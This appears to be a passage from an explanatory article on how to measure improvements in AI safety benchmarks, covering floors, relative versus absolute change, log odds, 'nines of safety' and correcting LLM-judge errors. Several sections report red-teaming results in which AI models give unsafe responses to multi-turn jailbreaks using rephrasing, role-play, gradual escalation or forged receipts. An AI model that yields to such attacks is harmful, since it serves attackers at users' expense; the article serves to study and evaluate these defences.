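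**The judge's false-alarm floor.** The false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that the judge marks as violating. A system with no real violations would have a measured violation rate equal to the false-alarm rate, so this rate is the natural bound if the aim is to measure real failures. Estimating it takes separate work, and using it as the bound assumes that it is the same for every system, which may be wrong. A judge is probably less likely to wrongly flag a flat refusal than a careful answer about a dangerous subject, so a system that refuses a lot could have a lower floor than one that explains.

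A system can also score below this floor by luck. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a perfect system tested on 1,000 prompts would get five false alarms on average, but three or fewer about a quarter of the time. If a system scores well below the floor in repeated tests, the floor is probably too high for that system.

**A human baseline.** Suppose a company tests its call-centre staff and finds that callers can trick them into revealing a customer's data in 1.5% of calls. The company might reasonably compare an AI system with that figure, but the comparison is fair only if the staff and the system faced the same attacks and the same judge graded both. It also assumes that human performance is the right standard, which is easier to defend for leaking an address than for helping to build a weapon. A system can do better than people, so falling below the human rate is a milestone that still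 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Zaim, Färe and Grosskopf (2001), in *An Economic Approach to Achievement and Improvement Indexes*, discuss a similar choice for countries. Life expectancy could be measured against the biological maximum or against a country taken as the baseline. They chose Australia, so a score above 1 means that a country did better than Australia. Denmark scored 0.94 in 1977 and 1.19 in 1980. Passing the reference does no harm to their index because it is a ratio of achievement levels, which stays positive. A shortfall becomes negative when a system passes the floor, and this causes trouble later. (Some benchmarks grade systems by their ratio to a reference system for this reason, among others.)

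**The best system so far.** Akhtar and colleagues used the best score as the ceiling in their study of saturated benchmarks. This assumes that other systems can achieve what one system has achieved, which is at least based on evidence. However, the floor moves whenever a system sets a new record. If the record is 0.5%, C closes 93% of its shortfall and B closes 86%. If a rival then scores 0.2%, B leads C by 79% to 78%, although neither system has changed. A system that sets a new record closes more than 100% of its shortfall from the old one, and its score becomes the new floor.

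Zaim and colleagues had the same problem when they rescaled each year's scores so that the best country got 100. Australia's score fell from 94.6 in 1977 to 75.1 in 1987, although it stayed at 1 on the original scale because Australia was the reference. The fall shows that the leading country had moved further ahead of Australia, but it doesn't show whether life in Australia got worse. They measured a country's improvement over time by comparing both years with the earlier year's best practice. Benchmark testers can likewise use one floor for the old and new versions of a system, even if somebody sets a record in between.

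**A tolerable rate set by policy.** A regulator or a company's safety team might decide that a violation rate of 0.8% is acceptable. Somebody has to be able to justify that number, and the right number depends on both the harm and the amount of use. A company may accept 0.8% for swearing but not for instructions on making nerve agents. Over ten million exposures, 0.8% is 80,000 failures. A system below the tolerable rate meets the policy, so capping its score at 100% would be reasonable. The cap hides the difference between a system at 0.6% and one at 0.006%, which matters if the policy turns out to be too lenient.

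With any candidate floor except zero, the formula gives the wrong sign for a system whose old rate was already below the floor. If the floor is 0.8% and a system improves from 0.6% to 0.3%, the formula gives 0.3 / (−0.2), or −150%. If the same system gets worse, from 0.6% to 0.7%, it gives +50%. If the old rate equals the floor, the formula divides by zero. Just above the floor, the score is very sensitive to small changes. A system at 0.9% would close its entire shortfall by producing one fewer unsafe response per thousand. In that range, the old and new violation rates are more informative than any share of the shortfall.

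### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

When a change makes a system less safe, the relevant bound is usually the worst possible rate, 100%. For a rise from x to y, the share of the remaining distance covered is

(y − x) / (100% − x)

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has published data for which this measure, the multiple and the change in points each pick out a different model. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares two kinds of attack on 15 proprietary models. In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one prompt and the model responds once. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can adapt during a conversation, for example by rephrasing a refused request. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

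The attack success rate was higher in the multi-turn test for 12 of the 15 models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Rise (points) | Multiple | Share of distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 21.94 | 9.0 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 55.25 | 4.1 | 67% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 54.15 | 2.6 | 82% |
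| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | 12.6 | 4.5 | 13% |

The rates are Cisco's, but the single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the rounded one reported by SC Media, a security news site. The last column and the multiples for Grok and Claude are calculated from these rates.

Among all 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro had the largest rise in percentage points, GPT-5.4 had the largest multiple, and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning covered the largest share of the distance to 100%. Someone who wants to know how many more attacks succeed per hundred would worry most about Gemini. A buyer who had relied on the single-turn score would have underestimated the multi-turn rate by the largest factor with GPT-5.4, whose multi-turn rate was nine times as high. Grok lost the largest share of its protection, with its safe-response rate falling from about 66% to 12%.

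Gemini and Grok are effectively tied on the percentage-point measure. Gemini leads by 1.1 points, but the sampling error on that comparison is about ±5.6 points if each model faced the average number of multi-turn attacks, 466. The leads of GPT-5.4 and Grok on the other two measures are harder to attribute to chance.

The choice of bound matters less here than it did for B and C. If the highest attainable rate were 90%, because some attacks could never succeed against any model, Grok would have covered 97% of the distance and Gemini 77%. No upper bound between 88.3% and 100% puts Gemini ahead.

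The choice between points and multiples affects one of Cisco's conclusions. In a blog post about the report, Cisco observes that wider gaps tended to come from developers whose public communications emphasise capability, and narrower ones from developers that emphasise safety. The gaps in percentage points fit this pattern, at 12.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 54 for Gemini and Grok. The multiples don't fit it, because Anthropic emphasises safety, yet the rate for its Claude Opus 4.5 rose about fivefold, from 2.19% to 11.16%, a larger multiple than Gemini's or Grok's.

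### What the gaps measure

The data give little support for reading each gap as the effect of giving an attacker more turns, because the two tests also seem to have used different prompts. Amazon's three Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, where Nova Lite's rate was 34.74 points lower, Nova Micro's was 34.06 points lower and Nova 2 Lite's was 26.16 points lower. Drops that large would be strange if the attacker had made the same requests with extra chances to succeed. The denominators also differ, because the multi-turn rate counts attacks, and each conversation had nearly five on average.

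*MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of jailbreaks against medical AI, tracked attacks turn by turn. On the first turn, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe responses 34.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31.8% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had fallen to 4.1%. The paper describes the final difference both as 74.7 points and as 19-fold. Either description is fine here, because the models started almost level and no choice of measure would change which one did better.

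Conley and Chang also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in their tests its rate rose, from no more than 3.64% in the single-turn test to 12.97% in the multi-turn test. The attacker may explain part of this difference. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Claude's rate fell to 4.1% under attacks written by GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker, the rate on the fourth turn was 33.7%. That figure is unreliable because the attacking model had refused to continue in 54% of conversations by then, but it suggests that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results depends as much on the attacker and the prompts as on the model under attack.

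A large multiple may also come from a single technique. In *APort Vault*, multi-turn attacks succeeded about 14 times as often as single-turn attacks across the six categories, but only about twice as often without the forged receipts. The paper therefore recommends reporting results by technique. Conley and Chang likewise want developers to publish a separate rate for each of five attack strategies, such as role-play or gradual escalation, because the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 points on every strategy.

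Cisco has a commercial interest in these results, because large gaps help to sell its product Cisco AI Defense. In its post, Cisco argues that if no model is safe on its own, protection has to come from outside the model, and then mentions the product. But Cisco is fairly open about the report's limits. The prompt collection deliberately includes many prompts with high success rates, so the results don't estimate how often attacks succeed in real use. The tests also left out the system prompts and filters that a finished product would normally have. The rates are best read as a comparison of bare models under one company's attacks.

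### The 15-point review threshold

Conley and Chang propose that companies manually review any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. The rule flags eight of the 15 models. Five did worse in the multi-turn test (Gemini 3 Pro, both versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2), and the other three, the Nova models, did better. Conley and Chang don't explain why they chose 15 points.

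Because the rule uses absolute change, it allows larger relative increases for models with low single-turn rates. Claude Opus 4.5 would have had to go from 2.19% to more than 17.19%, nearly an eightfold rise, to require review. The rule flags Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, though its rate less than doubled, from 23.98% to 43.47%. A rule based on multiples would have its own failures. A threefold threshold would flag at least eight models, including all five Claude models, but would pass Grok without reasoning, against which 88.3% of multi-turn attacks succeeded.

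The 15-point rule also flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, 7.89%, and passes Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate was twice as high. That is defensible if the review is meant to find models whose single-turn score is misleading, since Nova 2 Lite scored 34.05% on the single-turn test. But it would be a poor way to find the most dangerous models because, like the MLCommons Resilience Gap, it misses a model that does equally badly on both tests. A company that used the rule would also need a limit on the multi-turn rate.

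Another proposed rule, which has a clearer basis, would hold back a new release for review if its attack success rate rose by more than 3 points on any of the three most successful attack procedures or the three weakest content areas, such as hate speech. Conley and Chang chose 3 points because the largest margin of error on any model's single-turn rate was ±2.11 points. However, that margin is for all 2,006 prompts together, and each procedure or content area has only some of them. If a procedure had 200 prompts and a success rate of 37.5%, the overall rate for the most successful procedure in the study, the margin would be about ±6.7 points, so many of the rises that triggered a review would be due to chance.

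The more serious problem is that 3 points is a large change for a model whose attack success rate is already close to zero. The rate on one procedure could rise from 0.5% to 3%, six times as many successful attacks, without triggering a review.

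## Why gains in safety and cuts in failure can rank systems differently

System B's update cut its violation rate from 4% to 1%, a relative reduction of 75%. It also raised the safe-response rate from 96% to 99%, a relative gain of 3.1%. Both figures describe the same 30 responses in every 1,000. The absolute change is 3 points from either end, but the percentage depends on which rate goes in the denominator. With s₀ for the old safe-response rate and s₁ for the new one,

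relative gain in safe responses = (s₁ − s₀) / s₀

| System | Violation rate | Relative reduction in violations | Safe-response rate | Relative gain in safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% to 20% | 33% | 70% to 80% | 14.3% |
| B | 4% to 1% | 75% | 96% to 99% | 3.1% |
| C | 2% to 0.6% | 70% | 98% to 99.4% | 1.4% |

The updates rank B, C, A by cut in failure and A, B, C by gain in safety. The ranking by gain in safety matches the ranking by percentage points because the three starting safe-response rates are fairly similar, so dividing by them changes little. A system that starts with a safe-response rate of 96% can raise that rate by at most 4.2% of its starting value, even if it eliminates every failure.

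From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate of safe responses to single harmful requests fell by 1.1% in relative terms, while the rate of unsafe responses rose by 44%. Anthropic publishes the safe-response rate, so readers who calculate the percentage change from the published figures will get the 1.1% drop.

### Attainments and shortfalls in health

Health economists have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. Survival, vaccination and literacy rates all have an upper limit, so researchers can record either how much a population has attained or how far it falls short. Permanyer credits Clarke and colleagues (2002) with pointing out that measures of inequality can give conflicting results for attainment and shortfall.

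Suppose 99% of rich children and 96% of poor children survive in one country, while 90% and 80% survive in another. The ratio of rich to poor survival rates is 1.03 in the first country and 1.13 in the second, so the second looks more unequal. But poor children die four times as often as rich ones in the first country and only twice as often in the second, so the first looks more unequal when death rates are compared.

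*Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* found a similar conflict in data from 92 countries when it compared coverage with three doses of a standard childhood vaccine and the share of children with no dose. In general, absolute inequality between regions of a country was higher for three-dose coverage, while relative inequality was higher for the share with no dose. The main cause is again that a small denominator turns a small difference into a large ratio, although the two indicators aren't exact complements because some children get one or two doses.

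Economists have tried several ways to make measures of inequality in attainments consistent with measures of inequality in shortfalls. Erreygers (2009) looked for indices that give the same value for both. Lambert and Zheng, in the 2011 published version of their 2010 paper *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, required only that the two rankings agree. Lasso de la Vega and Aristondo (2012), in *Proposing indicators to measure achievement and shortfall inequality consistently*, proposed combining the two values into one indicator.

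### Clean water in Africa

Easterly (2009), in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, showed that the mirror problem can make a success look like a failure. The goals were United Nations targets for 2015, and many official reports concluded that sub-Saharan Africa would miss all of them. One target was to halve the share of people without clean water. In relative terms, Africa fell further behind other developing countries on this measure between 1970 and 2004, but it was catching up on the usual statistic, the share of people with clean water. The gap in percentage points, which is the same for both indicators, was also closing.

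In Easterly's hypothetical example, Latin America cuts its poverty rate from 10% to 5%, and Africa cuts its rate from 50% to 35%. Latin America has the larger relative reduction in poverty, 50% against 30%. But the share of people who aren't poor rises by 5.6% in Latin America and by 30% in Africa.

Easterly compared several ways of setting each target and concluded that targets based on absolute change would have been easier for Africa to meet than for other regions on all six indicators with usable data. The targets the campaign chose were harder for Africa in every case. He leaves open whether this was carelessness or a deliberate attempt to draw attention to the region.

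His data on child mortality also suggest that relative reductions may not treat everyone equally. Over 25-year periods between 1960 and 2005, countries that started with high mortality typically cut it by 35% to 40%, while those that started with low mortality cut it by 60% to 65%. A target of a two-thirds cut for every country therefore favoured those with low mortality. Nobody has shown that AI systems follow the same pattern, but a 75% cut may not be as attainable for a system that starts with a 30% failure rate as for one that starts at 4%.

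### Permanyer's two indices

Permanyer asked whether any measure of improvement could reward progress near the best value and still give the same ranking from both ends. He began with six requirements, or axioms:

- A small change in the rates makes only a small change in the score.
- A system that finishes safer, from the same start, scores higher.
- Multiplying every rate by the same constant doesn't reorder the improvements.
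- A gain of a given size counts for at least as much when it happens nearer the best value.
- The scores for two successive periods add up to a total that depends only on the first and last rates.
- Scores have fixed limits, which a system reaches by going all the way from the worst value to the best, or back.

The fourth axiom generalizes Sen's argument about life expectancy. It rules out the relative gain in safe responses, because under that measure each point gained counts for less as a system gets safer.

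Permanyer proved that only one family of indices satisfies the six axioms for achievements, and only one for shortfalls. For rates written as fractions between 0 and 1, their simplest versions are

achievement gain = s₁^α − s₀^α, where α is at least 1

shortfall cut = v₀^β − v₁^β, where β is above 0 and at most 1

The second has the same form as Kakwani's index, with β as the exponent. The further α and β are from 1, the more extra credit the scores give for gains near the best value. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

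| Exponent | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 or β = 1 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | A, B, C |
| α = 2 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 2.8 | A, B, C |
| α = 10 | 7.9 | 24.0 | 12.5 | B, C, A |
| β = 0.5 | 10.05 | 10.00 | 6.4 | A, B, C |
| β = 0.25 | 7.1 | 13.1 | 9.8 | B, C, A |

Both families can therefore rank A first or last, but their extra credit grows at different rates. In the achievement index with α = 2, each point of B's improvement counts 1.3 times as much as each point of A's. In the shortfall index with β = 0.25, it counts about six times as much. As the violation rate approaches zero, the credit per point in the achievement index levels off at α times its value under absolute change, while the credit per point in the shortfall index grows without limit.

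Permanyer's main theorem is that the two indices rank every pair of improvements in the same order only if α = β = 1. Both indices then measure absolute change and give no extra weight to gains near the best value.

For example, suppose B's failure rate falls from 4% to 1%, while a second system's falls from 3.9% to 0.95%. With α = 2, B's improvement scores 5.85 and the second system's scores 5.76. With β = 0.25, the scores are 13.1 and 13.2. The second system starts and finishes slightly safer but changes by less, and its better finish makes up for the smaller change only with β = 0.25.

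The proof generalises this example. Raise a system's starting safe-response rate by a tiny amount, and ask how much its final rate must rise to keep the score unchanged. The answer, as a fraction of the first rise, is

(s₀ / s₁)^(α − 1) for the achievement index

(v₁ / v₀)^(1 − β) for the shortfall index

For B, with α = 2 and β = 0.25, these fractions are 0.97 and 0.35. A system whose final rate rises by a fraction between these two will rank below B on the first index and above it on the second. The two fractions can be equal, although Permanyer writes that they differ for every improvement. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, for instance, they are equal when the safe-response rate rises from 50% to about 81%. The theorem still holds because it needs only one improvement for which they differ.

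### How often the rankings conflict

A theorem about some pair of improvements doesn't show that conflicts are common, so Permanyer tested this with census data on child survival from Malawi, Mali, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. He ranked each country's districts by each index and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of district pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

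Most tau values were above 0.8. The rankings agreed completely in only one comparison, for Rwanda with α = 5 and β = 0.5. For South Africa, tau fell to about 0.7 with some exponents, and Permanyer writes that up to 30% of pairs conflicted. But by his definition of tau, the share of pairs in conflict is (1 − τ) / 2, so the correct figure is about 15%, and a tau of 0.8 corresponds to 10%.

In the published version, Permanyer uses only the South African data, which cover 225 municipalities between 2001 and 2007. With β = 1, raising α from 1 to 2 lowered tau only to 0.989, so about one pair in 200 changed order. With α = 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduced tau to 0.828, so about one pair in 12 changed order. Child survival was above 90% almost everywhere, and in that range α has little effect on the credit per point, while β has a large effect. The same would be true for AI systems with violation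 rates below 10%.

Most South African municipalities got worse over the period, so this ranking mostly compares declines. The conflicts are also milder than among the three invented systems. Two of the three pairs of invented systems (A with B, and A with C) change order when ranked by relative cuts in failure instead of relative gains in safety, which gives a tau of −0.33. A's starting rate is 15 times C's, and conflicts are more likely when starting rates are so far apart.

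### Log odds

Permanyer's theorem applies only to indices that satisfy all six axioms. A measure that violates some of them can give more credit for progress near zero and still rank systems the same way whether it uses safety rates or failure rates, as log odds do.

The odds of failure are the violation rate divided by the safe-response rate. B's odds were 4/96, or 0.042, before the update and 1/99, or 0.010, after it. The log odds are the natural logarithm of this number, and the improvement is the amount by which they fall:

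ln(v₀ / s₀) − ln(v₁ / s₁)

Swapping failures and safe responses turns the fall into a rise of the same size, so the ranking doesn't change. Rearranging the formula shows why:

ln(v₀ / v₁) + ln(s₁ / s₀)

The change in log odds is the sum of the logarithm of the factor by which failures fall and the logarithm of the factor by which safety rises.

| System | Cut in failures | Gain in safety | Fall in log odds |
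|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| B | 1.39 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.01 | 1.22 |

The order is B, C, A, the same as by relative reduction. For B and C the second term is tiny, because a safe-response rate already close to 100% can hardly grow in relative terms. Although the formula is symmetrical, its result depends almost entirely on the cut in failures when violation rates are near zero, and on the gain in safety when they are near 100%. The symmetry therefore gives someone who thinks A's update should rank first no reason to change their mind.

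Some researchers prefer to report the odds ratio, which is the old odds of a violation divided by the new. It is about 1.7 for A, 4.1 for B and 3.4 for C. At low rates it is close to the ratio of the violation rates, which for B is 4, but at high rates the two can differ widely. In Cisco's tests, multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning succeeded 2.6 times as often as single-turn ones, but the odds of success were 14.6 times as high. Reading that odds ratio as "14.6 times as many successful attacks" would greatly overstate the difference. Grok also ranks ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (12.5) and GPT-5.4 (11.6) by odds ratio, although those two lead by points and by multiple respectively.

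Log odds break three of Permanyer's requirements. One is that scores have fixed limits, but log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. The correction for a recorded zero depends on the sample size.

Log odds also fail the axiom about multiplying every rate by a constant. Suppose a fourth system improves from 3% to 1.8%. Its log odds fall by 0.52, slightly less than A's 0.54. If the testers now replace a random half of the prompts with harmless ones that no system answers unsafely, all the rates halve. A then goes from 15% to 10%, a drop of 0.46 in log odds, while the fourth system goes from 1.5% to 0.9%, which is still a drop of 0.52. The ranking reverses even though the updates to the systems are the same. Relative reduction doesn't have this problem, and log odds barely have it when all the systems have low rates.

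Finally, when the safe-response rate is below 50%, log odds give the same gain a smaller score as safety rises. A rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.81, while a rise from 30% to 40% scores 0.44. The fourth axiom requires the opposite. Log odds satisfy it above 50%, so the flaw affects very weak systems, such as Grok in Cisco's multi-turn test, but not systems with failure rates near zero.

### Nines and orders of magnitude

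Near zero, log odds almost equal the logarithm of the violation rate, so a simpler approach is to count powers of ten. Engineers already describe a service that works 99.9% of the time as having "three nines" of availability. The mathematician Terence Tao (2021), in *Nines of safety*, proposed using the same unit for risks:

nines of safety = −log₁₀(v)

A violation rate of 10% is one nine, 1% is two nines, and 0.1% is three. Nines can be fractional, and Tao rounds them to the nearest tenth because estimates of risk are seldom more precise than that. System A goes from 0.5 nines to 0.7, B from 1.4 to 2.0, and C from 1.7 to 2.2.

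The gain in nines is the base-10 logarithm of v₀/v₁, so it always gives the same order as relative reduction. Using nines has two practical advantages. They make differences near 100% easier to see. Tao points out that success rates of 98% and 99% look almost identical but differ by 0.3 nines, while 50% and 51% differ by only 0.01. The gains from independent precautions can also be added together, so a filter that stops 80% of failures adds 0.7 nines, which would take B from 2.0 to 2.7. Tao suggests that people who debate a safety measure should ask "How many extra nines of safety does it add?"

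But the number of nines doesn't show whether a system is safe enough. Tao notes that people happily use weather forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time, which is 0.6 nines, while most would refuse to board an aircraft with three nines of safety against a crash. The number also depends on the exposure it covers. For a system that answers thousands of dangerous requests a day, two nines per response is far less safe than two nines per year.

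Nines don't solve the mirror problem, because they use only the violation rate. The same formula applied to the safe-response rate would rank the updates A, B, C. The LessWrong post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* uses base-10 log odds instead. These roughly count the nines (a probability of 0.9999 scores about 4), and switching between the safe-response rate and the violation rate changes only their sign.

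Industrial safety engineers use powers of ten more coarsely. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, has four safety integrity levels. For a rarely used protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows an average probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 each time the function is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

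If the violation rates of the three invented systems were failure probabilities of this kind, A would miss level 1 both before and after its update. B would stay at level 1, because 1% still falls within that band. Only C would move up, from level 1 to level 2. Bands like these are useful for setting a minimum standard, but a fourfold improvement can leave a system's level unchanged while a smaller one that crosses a boundary raises it. The comparison is also only numerical. The standard sets requirements for how engineers design and build the system as well as for its failure rate, and a shutdown valve doesn't face an attacker who looks for its weak points.

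Logarithmic scales may be hard for non-specialists to read. *Risk language and dialects* recommended one as a common language for risks that range up to the remote chance of being killed by lightning, but said researchers still needed to test whether such scales help people. A developer who writes "0.6 nines safer" should at least add "from 4% to 1%".

### Whether the choice of scale is a value judgement

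Harper, King and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, challenged the assumption that values come in only when people interpret measurements. They found that many common measures of inequality contain judgements about what matters, and that these judgements can lead to radically different readings of the same data. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* warns that an analyst can easily present whichever measure best supports a chosen conclusion, and that a variable with both a lower and an upper bound adds further complications. Wagstaff (2016), in *Value Judgments in Health Inequality Measurement*, concluded that analysts should make the judgements explicit and let policymakers choose between them.

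Researchers often report results without accounting for the limits of a bounded measure. In *When the technical is also normative*, Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022) reviewed studies that used the concentration index, which measures how closely health follows income, or one of its variants. When health has an upper limit, the standard index's possible range shrinks as average health improves, so a low score may partly reflect a healthy population. Of the 40 studies with bounded health measures, 20 acknowledged that the range could vary, and only two reported their results in relation to it.

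On this view, the disagreement over A, B and C has no correct resolution, because each metric weights an extra safe response differently and the data can't show which weighting is right. As safe responses become more common, each extra one counts for less when measured by relative gains in safety, more when measured by relative cuts in failure, and the same when measured by absolute change.

Easterly's discussion of child mortality suggests a good reply. He argues that absolute change is the correct measure of the welfare gain if a child's death is equally bad everywhere, and that percentage change is appropriate only if an additional death matters less where mortality is already high. So people do have to make a value judgement about deaths, but that judgement then determines the scale. Similarly, if every violation does the same harm and the three systems get equal use, the right scale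 is absolute change, which puts A first and has no mirror problem.

Sometimes each additional failure does less harm than the one before. Suppose each system guards one secret and faces 100 independent attempts to extract it, and a second leak does no further damage. A's chance of leaking the secret stays near 100% after its update, while B's falls from 98% to 63% and C's from 87% to 45%. C's update is now the most valuable, followed by B's and then A's. This order follows from the description of the harm, although none of the standard measures gives it for these three systems at a floor of zero.

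Other disputes over scale are also partly factual. According to *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education in Scotland*, Mackenbach and colleagues argued that a smaller absolute gap in health between social groups should count as success, because relative gaps are harder to narrow while health is improving. Data can test the claim about relative gaps, and some measures have shown these gaps narrowing in Britain and the United States.

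The reply still requires value judgements about how bad a leaked address is compared with help for a poisoner, and about whether a developer deserves credit for difficult work that prevents few failures. Developers also rarely know how harm grows with the number of failures. But a tester who ranks updates by nines or log odds can be expected to explain why a percentage point near zero should count for more than one elsewhere. One good reason is that the first leak does nearly all the damage, which is true for some benchmarks but not others.

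## Grading errors and the lowest score a benchmark can show

The judge that graded systems A, B and C made no mistakes, but real judges make two kinds. They flag a fraction a of safe responses as violating (the false-alarm rate) and pass a fraction m of violating responses as safe (the miss rate).

If a system's true violation rate is p, the judge correctly flags p(1 − m) of all responses and wrongly flags (1 − p)a of them. The benchmark reports the sum:

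observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Collecting the terms in p gives

observed rate = a + p(1 − a − m)

A perfectly safe system has p = 0, so it scores a, not zero.

Suppose an update halves a system's true rate from 2% to 1%, and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 1% and misses nothing. The observed rate is 2% + 98% × 1% = 2.98% before the update and 1% + 99% × 1% = 1.99% after it. The observed drop of 0.99 percentage points is close to the true drop of 1 point, but the observed relative reduction is 33% instead of 50%.

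Misses lower the observed rate. With no false alarms it is p(1 − m), so if a judge misses 20% of violations, B's fall from 4% to 1% appears as a fall from 3.2% to 0.8%. The relative reduction is still 75%, because the factor 1 − m cancels, but the absolute change shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4.

When the true violation rate is near zero, false alarms distort the score much more than misses do. A system with a true rate of 1% gives 99 safe responses for every violating one, so a one-point increase in the false alarm rate raises its score 99 times as much as a one-point increase in the miss rate lowers it.

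False alarms can also change which update has the largest relative reduction. The table assumes a judge that misses nothing.

| False-alarm rate | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 75% | 70% | B, C, A |
| 1% | 32% | 60% | 47% | B, C, A |
| 5% | 28% | 32% | 19% | B, A, C |
| 10% | 24% | 20% | 11% | A, B, C |

At 10%, relative reduction gives the same order as absolute change, because false alarms make up most of the starting rate for B and C. The order by absolute change stays the same throughout, since grading errors scale every change down by the same factor, 1 − a − m.

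Testers who know the false-alarm rate can use it as the floor and calculate the share of shortfall closed. In the first example, that share is 0.99 / (2.98 − 1), or 50%, which is the true reduction. Both kinds of error cancel as long as the judge's error rates are the same before and after the update.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives the true rate:

p = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − m)

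Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also raise false alarms and miss cases. It works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning that it flags a larger share of violating responses than of safe ones. Otherwise, the denominator is zero or negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this better-than-chance condition.

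*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model judges. It estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have graded. In simulations with error rates of 30% and 10%, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals built from the uncorrected score almost never did.

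The price is extra uncertainty, because a and m are themselves estimates. If o is the observed rate on n responses, and the calibration set has n₁ safe and n₂ violating responses, then

variance of p ≈ [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/n₁ + p²m(1 − m)/n₂] / (1 − a − m)²

Suppose the testers grade 1,000 responses, observe a rate of 1.99%, and estimate the 1% false-alarm rate from 200 safe responses, two of which the judge flagged. The corrected rate is 1%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.8 points. Even an unlimited number of prompts would only reduce the standard error to 0.7 points, because the uncertainty comes mainly from those 200 safe responses.

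Most labelling effort should therefore go to safe responses. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work gives 49 safe responses for every violating one when the observed violation rate is 2% and the error rates are equal.

It may be better still to have people grade the benchmark directly. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same number of human labels to correct for a judge's errors, and let the judge grade an unlimited number of responses. By their formula, a judge with error rates of 1% gives a more precise estimate than people alone only if the true violation rate is above about 1%. With error rates of 5%, the true rate must be above about 6%. Many of the best systems now score below both thresholds.

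Other methods can be more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's because it stays unbiased when violations are more common in the calibration set than in the benchmark. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

### The MLCommons judge

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark fails this requirement. Maple and colleagues report that their judge passed 16.4% of the violating responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These are exactly the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in the formula. Applied to the observed rate under attack, 18.65%, the correction gives

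(18.65 − 37.9) / (100 − 37.9 − 16.4) = −19.25 / 45.7 ≈ −42%

For the baseline rate of 11.08% it gives −59%. A violation rate can't be negative, so the published error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own responses. (This is arithmetic on the published figures, not a result that Maple and colleagues report.)

At baseline, eight systems each answered 264 prompts, and the judge flagged about 234 of the 2,112 responses. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, it would have flagged about 800 even if every response had been safe. Unless it missed more than four-fifths of the real violations, its false-alarm rate on these responses was at most 11%. For plain prompts about violent crimes, where it flagged only 1.56% of responses, the rate must have been lower still.

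The error rates come from a different set of responses. Reviewers labelled 859 responses that 12 systems produced from 15 prompts and 10 jailbreak techniques. Two of the techniques in the final benchmark were missing from that set, and one person labelled most of it. Maple and colleagues also chose the judge by its performance on this set. Choosing it this way would normally make the error rates look too low, so it can't explain why they are too high.

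A more likely explanation is that the labelled set contained more responses that are hard to grade. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of flat refusals and 40% of safe answers that discuss the dangerous subject at length. Its false-alarm rate is 4.9% if nine in ten safe responses are flat refusals, but 36% if only one in ten is.

In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, people checked 500 responses and found 314 of them safe. The judge had flagged 43 of those 314, or 14%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then explained the danger or suggested something legitimate.

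Maple and colleagues accept that their absolute rates are not precise and that the judge's errors are well above their target. They tuned the judge to miss few violations, which tends to raise false alarms. This is sensible for a filter on a live system, but it raises the lowest score a benchmark can show.

### How much judges' error rates vary

Early jailbreak studies often counted any response that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that existing grading methods rated jailbreaks as much more successful than human judges did. The paper introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark whose judge checks whether the system refused and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

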